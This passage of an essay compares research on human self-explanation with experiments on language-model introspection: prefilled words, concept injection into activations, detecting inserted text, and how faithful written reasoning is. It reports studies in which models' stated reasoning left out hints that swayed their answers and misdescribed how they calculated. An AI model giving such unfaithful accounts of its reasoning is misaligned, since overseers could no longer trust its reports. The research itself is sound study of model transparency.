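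The trick also gave people a false belief about what they had done, much as hearing the wrong word in their own voice misled the speakers in the Stroop test. Someone holding a photograph he believes he chose will naturally look for his reasons in it. If he were holding the one he had actually chosen, he might do the same, but he might also remember what had attracted him.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many participants still failed to notice in later experiments that took account of attention, interest in the task and social pressure. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom, people chose between abstract patterns as well as faces. In a later memory test they often remembered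 the substituted picture as their own choice, so searching their memories would have done little to correct the mistake.

### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers builds a theory of self-knowledge on evidence of this kind in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He thinks people have a single mental system for understanding minds, which evolved to help them understand one another. When they turn it on themselves, it has to work from the same general sort of evidence, which is what they can see, hear and feel. This includes their inner speech and mental images, what they are doing, and the situation they are in. So I may be directly aware of saying to myself "I'll ring her tomorrow", but I have to interpret those words to learn that I have decided to ring her. They might have expressed a wish, or been a line I was rehearsing for a play.

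The interpretation is fast and unconscious, and Carruthers points out that the same is true when we interpret others. We seem to simply hear that a friend is annoyed, without working it out from her tone of voice.

Carruthers's theory is close to Ryle's view that I know more about myself than about you partly because I overhear my own silent remarks. But Ryle had no interest in unconscious processes, whereas Carruthers needs them to explain both how people make decisions and how they then interpret those decisions.

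According to the theory, the system that interpreted P.S.'s behaviour had information about a chicken's claw and a hand pointing to a shovel, and it produced the best explanation it could. The theory also explains why he felt no difference between the true and false halves of his answer, since he had reached both in the same way.

A critic can accept all these experiments and still say that people know some of their decisions directly, and interpret their own behavior only when direct knowledge fails. Carruthers replies that this account is more complicated than his own, and that its defenders have to explain why people can't tell which method they are using. His simpler theory does have an advantage here, but the evidence that people sometimes interpret themselves comes mostly from experiments designed to mislead them or hide the real cause. Both theories would lead us to expect interpretation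 in such cases.

Mara is a harder case for Carruthers, because once she had dealt with the soles, she knew she was going on to the wine before she had said anything about it. He can say that she inferred her intention from the bill in front of her, or from an image or some inner speech. When people report a definite thought that came without words or images, he replies that they must have inferred it from what they were looking at and doing. He may be right, but this part of his theory is difficult to test, because anyone who looks for a sensory clue can nearly always find one.

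### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) interpret Nisbett and Wilson's experiments differently. They hold that people can report what they are attending to at the moment, and can often still remember it shortly afterwards. If a researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, and the answer is often wrong. The students had attended to "ocean–moon" when they learned it, but presumably not to any connection between the moon and the detergent.

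Their favoured method is to ask people to think aloud. They distinguish three levels of report:

1. A person says aloud what is already in words in her mind.
2. She puts into words something that was not verbal, such as a mental picture.
3. She does further work, for instance by picking out certain thoughts or explaining them.

Mara was reporting at the lowest level when she added up the bill for her friends. If they had asked her to justify every sum, she would have had to think about things she would otherwise have ignored. Ericsson and Simon predict that thinking aloud at the first two levels may slow a person's thinking but won't change its course, while the third level can change it.

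Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this prediction in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, which combines 94 comparisons, involving nearly 3,500 people, between those who spoke while doing a task and those who did it in silence. People who only thought aloud did about as well as the silent group but took longer. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent group, so explaining had changed what they did.

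These figures are averages over many kinds of task. Some researchers have found that thinking aloud makes people worse at recognising faces or solving insight puzzles, where they may not be able to put the useful part of their thinking into words. Even when thinking aloud doesn't disturb a person's thoughts, she can leave out a great deal. Mara's friends heard every total she reached, but not how she added seven and forty-two to get forty-nine.

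Ericsson and Simon think researchers can check people's reports of their thinking instead of taking them at their word. Suppose someone who has solved a problem says she broke it into smaller goals. She might say this because it is what sensible people do. But if she names a particular goal, and it fits both the problem and the rest of her behaviour, it is hard to explain how she could have named it without remembering it. They compare this to experimenters asking people for the solution to a problem, instead of just asking them to raise a hand when they have solved it.

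The same test is useful outside the laboratory. Someone who says "I nearly took the other flat, but then I saw the damp behind the wardrobe" is much more likely to be reporting a memory than someone who says "I weighed up the pros and cons", which could describe almost any decision. Finding damp behind the wardrobe would be further evidence that the memory is real.

### A hundred choices between two homes

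Nisbett and Wilson had asked for evidence that people can explain their choices better than an outsider can. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) provide some in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two imaginary rental homes, each described in a table by nine features, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards they said how much each feature had mattered to them.

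The researchers then estimated from the choices how much weight each person had really given to each feature. In the simplest case, they assumed that a person adds up the features of a home like this:

*value of a home = (weight of size × score for size) + (weight of kitchen × score for kitchen) + …*

Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2, and ignores everything else. One home scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The other scores 1 for size and 0 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.8, and she takes it. The researchers can learn very little about her weights from a single choice, but after 100 choices, only some combinations of weights fit the choices she made. They could then compare the best-fitting weights with the ones she reported.

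People's reported weights agreed closely with their estimated weights. The correlation between the two averaged .80 in one study of homes and .86 in another. It averaged .57 in a third study, in which people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding those people lowered the averages for homes only to .75 and .82.

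People were less accurate about their method. The researchers asked them whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as deciding by a single feature or counting all the important features equally. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method entirely correctly, compared with the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing.

To test whether people had only inferred their weights from their choices, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for inferring the weights accurately. The observers did fairly well. But the people who had made the choices did better, by .17 for homes and .25 for films, so by Nisbett and Wilson's own test they were aware of what had influenced them.

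The choosers may still have known something about themselves without remembering how they chose. A woman who has always hated small rooms could report that size mattered to her without recalling any of the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. They also found that observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, sex and similar respects.

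Before publishing, the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The scientists expected an average correlation of .44, only three expected at least .80, and senior academics were the most pessimistic. Judging by these results, experts had come to underestimate people's self-knowledge.

But the task helped the participants. They had the features in front of them, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and were instructed to notice how they were choosing. Other researchers found poor agreement between what parents said mattered to them in a school and what their choices implied. Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and how reflective and insightful they rated themselves on questionnaires did not predict it.

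This is consistent with the stockings result. Morris and his colleagues asked about features that a person might give as her reasons for choosing a home, not about whether she was more likely to choose the home on the right. Someone could know precisely how much she cares about a good kitchen without knowing that she favours whatever she looks at last.

### When to believe an explanation

People's explanations of their acts become less accurate with time, mainly because people forget. In most of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, the subjects explained themselves within minutes or seconds, and many still got it wrong, but they could at least remember what had been in front of them. After a longer delay, a person may forget the real influence or remember one that was never there. Nisbett and Wilson also expect her explanation to become more stereotyped, like Mara's "to cheer everyone up", which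 anyone might say about any joke.

The accuracy of a person's explanation depends more on whether she attended to the cause. Nisbett and Wilson agree that if a stranger walks up and hits you, you can say correctly why you dislike him. They list influences that people tend to miss, such as the order in which things came, a person's tone of voice, or something that didn't happen. I may think a colleague dislikes me because of a remark he made, when the real reason I think so is that he has never smiled at me. People also look for large causes of large effects. Insomniacs asked why they slept badly blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked an overheated bedroom.

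People are generally more reliable about what they did than about what caused it. They can be wrong about both, like the children who described sums they had not done. But a person can often remember an act, or the thought that preceded it. To say what caused the act, she has to claim that she would have acted differently without that cause. Mara can't remember what she would have done if her friend had kept quiet about the prices. Her best evidence is what she does on other evenings, which her friends may have noticed too.

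If a person thought about her reason before she acted, she can remember it as she remembers any other thought. She may still be wrong to suppose that it moved her to act, like a manager who decides against an applicant for one reason and mistakenly gives another.

None of these studies directly tests whether people explain planned acts better than unplanned ones, though one might expect them to, since someone who plans has usually considered some reasons beforehand. The nearest comparison is in the experiment with the faces, where some people had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some took as long as they liked. Those who took their own time noticed more of the switches, but those with five seconds did no better than those with two. The experiment compared hurried choices with unhurried ones, which is different from comparing spontaneous choices with planned ones, and it measured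 whether people knew which face they had chosen, not whether they could say why.

People might also explain a planned act less accurately than an unplanned one. A man who has spent a month deciding to leave his job has had time to collect respectable reasons for it, and he may remember them all perfectly. To find out whether he decided to leave because of those reasons, we would want to know what he said on the day the idea first occurred to him, before anyone had asked him to justify it.

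## Whether language models can tell what they meant to say

In most experiments on people, researchers changed what someone saw or heard after an act but could not change what the person had meant to do. With a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers can alter the internal state that led up to a word and then ask the model whether it meant to say that word.

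### Inserting a word and adding a concept

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate how probable each possible next token is. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In a chat, the text so far includes the user's messages and what the model has already written.

The model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*, which represent what the model has worked out so far, for instance that the passage is in French or that it is about bread. The model stores some of this information and uses it when it processes later tokens. After the model has answered a question, its words and the stored results of the calculations that came before them are both records of what happened.

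Anyone who controls the program can write words into the model's side of the conversation, which researchers call *prefilling*. Nothing in the text marks the inserted words as somebody else's, and the model continues from them.

Researchers can also add a concept to the activations without changing any words. They record the activations when the model is about to answer "Tell me about bread", then subtract the average activations for the same request about other things. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 for bread and averaged 2, 1 and 0 for everything else. The difference, 0, 4 and 1, would stand for bread. Researchers then add it to the activations in another conversation:

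*new activations = old activations + strength × concept*

At a strength of 2, they would add 0, 8 and 2.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, combined the two techniques. He tested nine Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, where he works. He asked each model to name the word it thought of when it read a line such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall." Before the model could answer, he filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. Then he asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

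Lindsey then repeated the conversation, this time adding the concept of bread to the activations at the words of the line, before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models he tested, now accepted the inserted word more often and made up reasons why it had come to mind. Its reason for "bread" was so strange that the model then backed away from it.

He repeated this with 50 random pairs of lines and words. Another model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Three comparisons helped him work out what made the difference:

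| What Lindsey added | Where he added it | What Opus 4.1 did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Usually disowned the word |
| The concept of the inserted word | At the line, before the answer | Disowned the word less often |
| The concept of some other word | At the line, before the answer | Disowned the word more often than with the matching concept |
| The concept of the inserted word | At the question about whether it was an accident | Showed no similar change |

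So the effect depended on which concept he added, when he added it, and where in the network he added it. It was greatest in a layer slightly over halfway through. Adding the concept in a layer about two-thirds of the way through, which had worked best in his other experiments, had no effect.

Lindsey plots the rates in charts but gives no percentages in the text. Opus 4.1 and the slightly older Opus 4 showed the largest drops in disowning. Many of the other models showed smaller drops, but these are hard to interpret because Lindsey reported the largest drop he found for each model at any layer and any of five strengths. With 50 trials in each condition, one reply moves the rate by two percentage points, so the largest of many differences would probably be above zero even if the added concept had no effect.

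Lindsey uses "intention" to mean a model's stored prediction of what it was going to say. He thinks that Opus 4.1 checks an inserted word against this prediction. On this account, if researchers also change the prediction to match the word, the model concludes that it meant to say it. In the experiment on substituted speech, the researchers changed the words but not the intention.

But the model could have reached the same answer without consulting any earlier prediction. Perhaps the added concept made the line itself seem related to bread, and the model then worked out afresh that "bread" was a natural reply. Lindsey checked that the models could still repeat the line word for word, so he had not simply overwritten it, but a model could repeat the line correctly and still associate it with bread. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between working out the answer again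 from the text and looking up a finished intention. His experiment shows that the model's answer depends on its state before the word appeared, but not exactly where in this range the process falls.

### Checking only when asked

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, later looked for the stored intention more directly. They gave Meta's model Llama-3.1-70B eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," 50 times each. It chose the same topic much more often than its *base* version, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The assistant version had largely settled on a topic before its first word.

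They then wrote the opening words of some of the model's answers, such as "Haggis is", and told it to report, after answering, whether anyone had done so. On five kinds of topic, the model gave the correct answer, that someone had, a probability of 56 to 99 per cent. Next, they replaced what the model had stored about the open request with what it would have stored if the user had said "Describe haggis." The probability fell below 1 per cent for four of the topics and to 16 per cent for the other. When the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in the stored information from a request about something else could make it wrongly report that someone had written its opening.

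The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. So the model seems to check by comparison whether the words are its own when it has to report, not while it is writing. This is a little like Ryle's example of a person humming a tune, who need not keep naming it.

G. and Lindsey say they replaced the model's intention. But they took the replacement from a conversation with a different request, so they may have changed the model's record of what the user had asked. If the user had said "Describe haggis," an answer beginning "Haggis is" would need no explanation. Lindsey's experiment with inserted words is less open to this objection, because he added only a concept and confirmed that the models could still read the line.

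The model also reacts to words that are not its own in a way that does not affect its verdict. Its predictions of the next token are much more definite when it continues its own text than when it continues another model's. G. and Lindsey trace part of this difference to a representation of how surprising the last token was. When they changed only the part of the activations that carries this information, the verdict stayed the same. Logan and Crump found something comparable in typists, who slowed down after their own mistakes but relied on the screen to judge which mistakes were theirs.

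Newer models can spot inserted text too, though not reliably. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbuster games, then inserted passages arguing for the choice each model had consistently rejected. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 per cent of these passages as inserted, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. When the inserted passage was an earlier answer or a piece of reasoning, in about a quarter of cases the model went back to its usual choice but still said that the passage was its own.

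### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Much of the dispute over these findings concerns a different experiment in Lindsey's paper. He told the models that he could inject "thoughts" into them and would do so in half the trials. He then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from what it had already written.

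Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, think this result combines two abilities. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose workings researchers can inspect. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent replies, but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" about three times out of four. "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from the other model, Llama 3.1 405B. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete words, whatever the researchers had injected.

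If a model could dimly observe the injected concept, some of its wrong guesses would probably be close, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without detecting what it is. When the models do name the right concept, they do so because the injection makes them more likely to say that word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour, although the answer "apple" is even less informative than Mara's "to cheer everyone up".

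In another test, they wrote the concept word into the conversation beforehand, so that the model seemed to have said "Bread" where it would normally have said "Ok". This helped the model name the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection. It caused no false reports when there was no injection, so the models were not just reacting to an odd word in the text.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that injections sometimes made Qwen agree with statements that were certainly false. At one setting it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it said that another model had received an injected thought as often as it said that it had received one itself. They therefore rely on the layers where reports about itself were clearly more frequent. *Feeling the Strength but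 Not the Source* (2025) studies a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and attributes all of that model's success at answering yes or no to a general shift towards "yes".

This explanation fits the inserted-word experiment less well. A model that detected only that something was unusual should accept "bread" no more readily after an injection of bread than after an injection of another word. Opus 4.1 accepted it more readily after an injection of bread, so its answer depended in some way on the content of the injection. Lindsey's two experiments also worked best at different layers, which suggests that they test more than one ability.

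In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked inside Google's Gemma 3 27B to see how it detects an injection. They found a group of features that make the model answer "No" by default. An injection activates other features, which vary by concept and suppress this default answer. The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

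They also traced when in training the ability appears. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another model, whose developers have published versions from each stage of its training, the ability was still missing after the model had learned to imitate good answers. It appeared after the model had trained on pairs of answers, one better than the other, although nobody had trained it to detect injections.

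Some of this training also seems to hide the ability, because it teaches assistants to refuse certain requests and to deny that they have thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations associated with refusing, the share of injections Gemma detected rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false reports rose from none to 7 per cent. A model may therefore have information that it doesn't report, much as the children in Siegler and Stern's experiment may have noticed a shortcut before they were willing to mention it.

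But encouragement can also make reports less accurate. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), under one set of instructions, Llama-3.3-70B was right in 75 per cent of trials about whether there had been an injection. Adding a document favourable to the idea that models can introspect lowered its accuracy to 38 per cent, largely because the model reported an injection in nearly every trial without one.

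### What a correct report proves

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's injection test by noticing that something was unusual, without detecting that its activations had been altered, because in his trials the two always went together. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in writing that it was obsessed with a certain thing and that everything it wanted to say was related to that thing.

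When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these written instructions as injections. When the researchers added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance, mostly choosing injection, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

This is good evidence that these models cannot tell where a disturbance comes from, but weaker evidence that they have no access to the disturbance itself. A woman may correctly notice that she keeps thinking about food without being able to tell whether the cause is hunger or a bakery she has just walked past. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their origin. They conclude only that success in the original test does not establish self-monitoring.

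They also set a higher standard than Lindsey meets. The view they examine is that a system introspects only if it represents its own states *as* its states. A simple rule could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers got too large, but few people would say it was examining itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies in part that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, as long as the disturbance does not directly cause the words of the report. The study identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an alteration and which position it names.

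It is unknown whether Opus 4.1 meets the higher standard when it accepts or disowns "bread". It might only compare the word with a stored prediction and apologise if they differ. That comparison would be enough for the narrower task of telling an inserted word from one it was about to say.

There is another reason not to conclude too much from a correct report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine short sentences, altered its activations at one of them and asked which one. They also trained a *probe*, a simple statistical tool that tries to work out the answer from the model's activations. They repeated the test on versions of the model OLMo 3 32B saved at different points in its training:

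| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing among the nine sentences would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. Early in training, then, the activations contained the answer, but the model could not report it. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from hundreds of examples with the right answers, while the model received none. Still, the gap shows why finding information inside a system does not show that the system can report it.

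Rubin and colleagues also conclude that a model that learns to report the trace left by an alteration may still be unable to report anything more complicated, such as how it reached an answer, because the trace is very easy to find. Even in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, the probe found the right sentence 37 per cent of the time. The finished model's success also depended heavily on the details, falling to 38 per cent when the researchers made the alteration a few layers later.

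### Sums, rhymes and hints

Researchers have checked some models' accounts of their own reasoning against the models' internal computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimates the total, another determines that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey notes in his later paper that models can fail to describe how they calculate.

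The model's explanation is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but it does not describe how the model got that answer. The model had learned from a lot of writing in which people explain addition, and it gave the explanation that people usually give. In this it was more like the children who described sums they had not done than like Mara, who had no explanation for one of her sums.

The same researchers found that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it", and the model represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The stored word helped determine the words before it, so it was more like an aim than the answer to a sum is. A comedian who knows how her joke will end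 chooses her words in a similar way. But this doesn't show that the model could have told anyone which rhyme it had chosen.

Other tests concern models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

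The results do not show that the models were hiding the hint, even though, unlike Nisbett and Wilson's students, they had it in front of them when they answered. A model's written reasoning is text it produces before answering, and the hint can affect the answer through the activations without appearing in that text. The reasoning may also be sound. If a model reads that a professor chose A and then argues correctly for A, its argument is as good as it would have been without the professor, but it will mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose A.

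Models do better when they describe preferences that researchers have trained into them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options by giving random weights to their features, a design that resembles the study of choices between rental homes. The models reported these weights accurately without seeing their earlier choices, and further training improved their reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general beliefs about what people want.

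As Singh and colleagues point out, Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about their preferences instead of observing their decisions as they made them. The same doubt arose about the people choosing homes. In both cases the reports are accurate about what usually affects the choice, but they are weaker evidence of what happened on a particular occasion, as the experiment with the hints shows.

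### Predicting a word and intending it

Calling a model's stored prediction an intention raises the question of how the two differ. People can predict words they don't intend to say, like the wife who could predict her husband's story of the missed ferry. A language model uses the same kind of calculation to predict the user's words and to produce its own. Lindsey calls the model's predictions intentions when it is writing as the assistant, because the program then picks the next word from them.

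In a base model, this difference lies mostly in what people do with the output. Further training seems to change the model's computation as well. G. and Lindsey found that trained models make much more definite predictions when writing as the assistant than when predicting the user's part of a conversation. Llama's predictions were also more definite when it continued its own text than when it continued someone else's, but its base version showed little difference.

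Anscombe's shopping list also suggests testing whether a model changes its prediction or its words when the two don't match. When Wang and colleagues inserted reasoning in favour of the choice Opus 4.5 usually rejects, the model returned to its usual choice about half the time. In those cases, its earlier preference corrected the answer, as an intention would. In the rest, it followed the inserted reasoning as a reader might follow someone else's argument.

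The inserted-word experiment could not test this, because the model had no chance to correct the word before Lindsey asked about it. The model's task was also to say whatever word came to mind. A person who answers "bread" in a word-association game knows that she is playing and that she said what occurred to her, but she did not set out to say "bread" in particular. When she says that she meant it, she is only denying that it was a slip. At most, then, Opus 4.1 can sometimes tell whether a word matches what it was going to say. Testing whether it can say what it was trying to achieve would take a different experiment.

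Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer in a way they can't with a person. Mara cannot repeat the evening without her friend's remark about the prices, but researchers can run the same conversation with a model many times with the hint and many times without it. They can then measure how much difference the hint makes and compare the result with the model's explanation. Unless someone tells the model about those other runs, it has to explain its answer from a single conversation.
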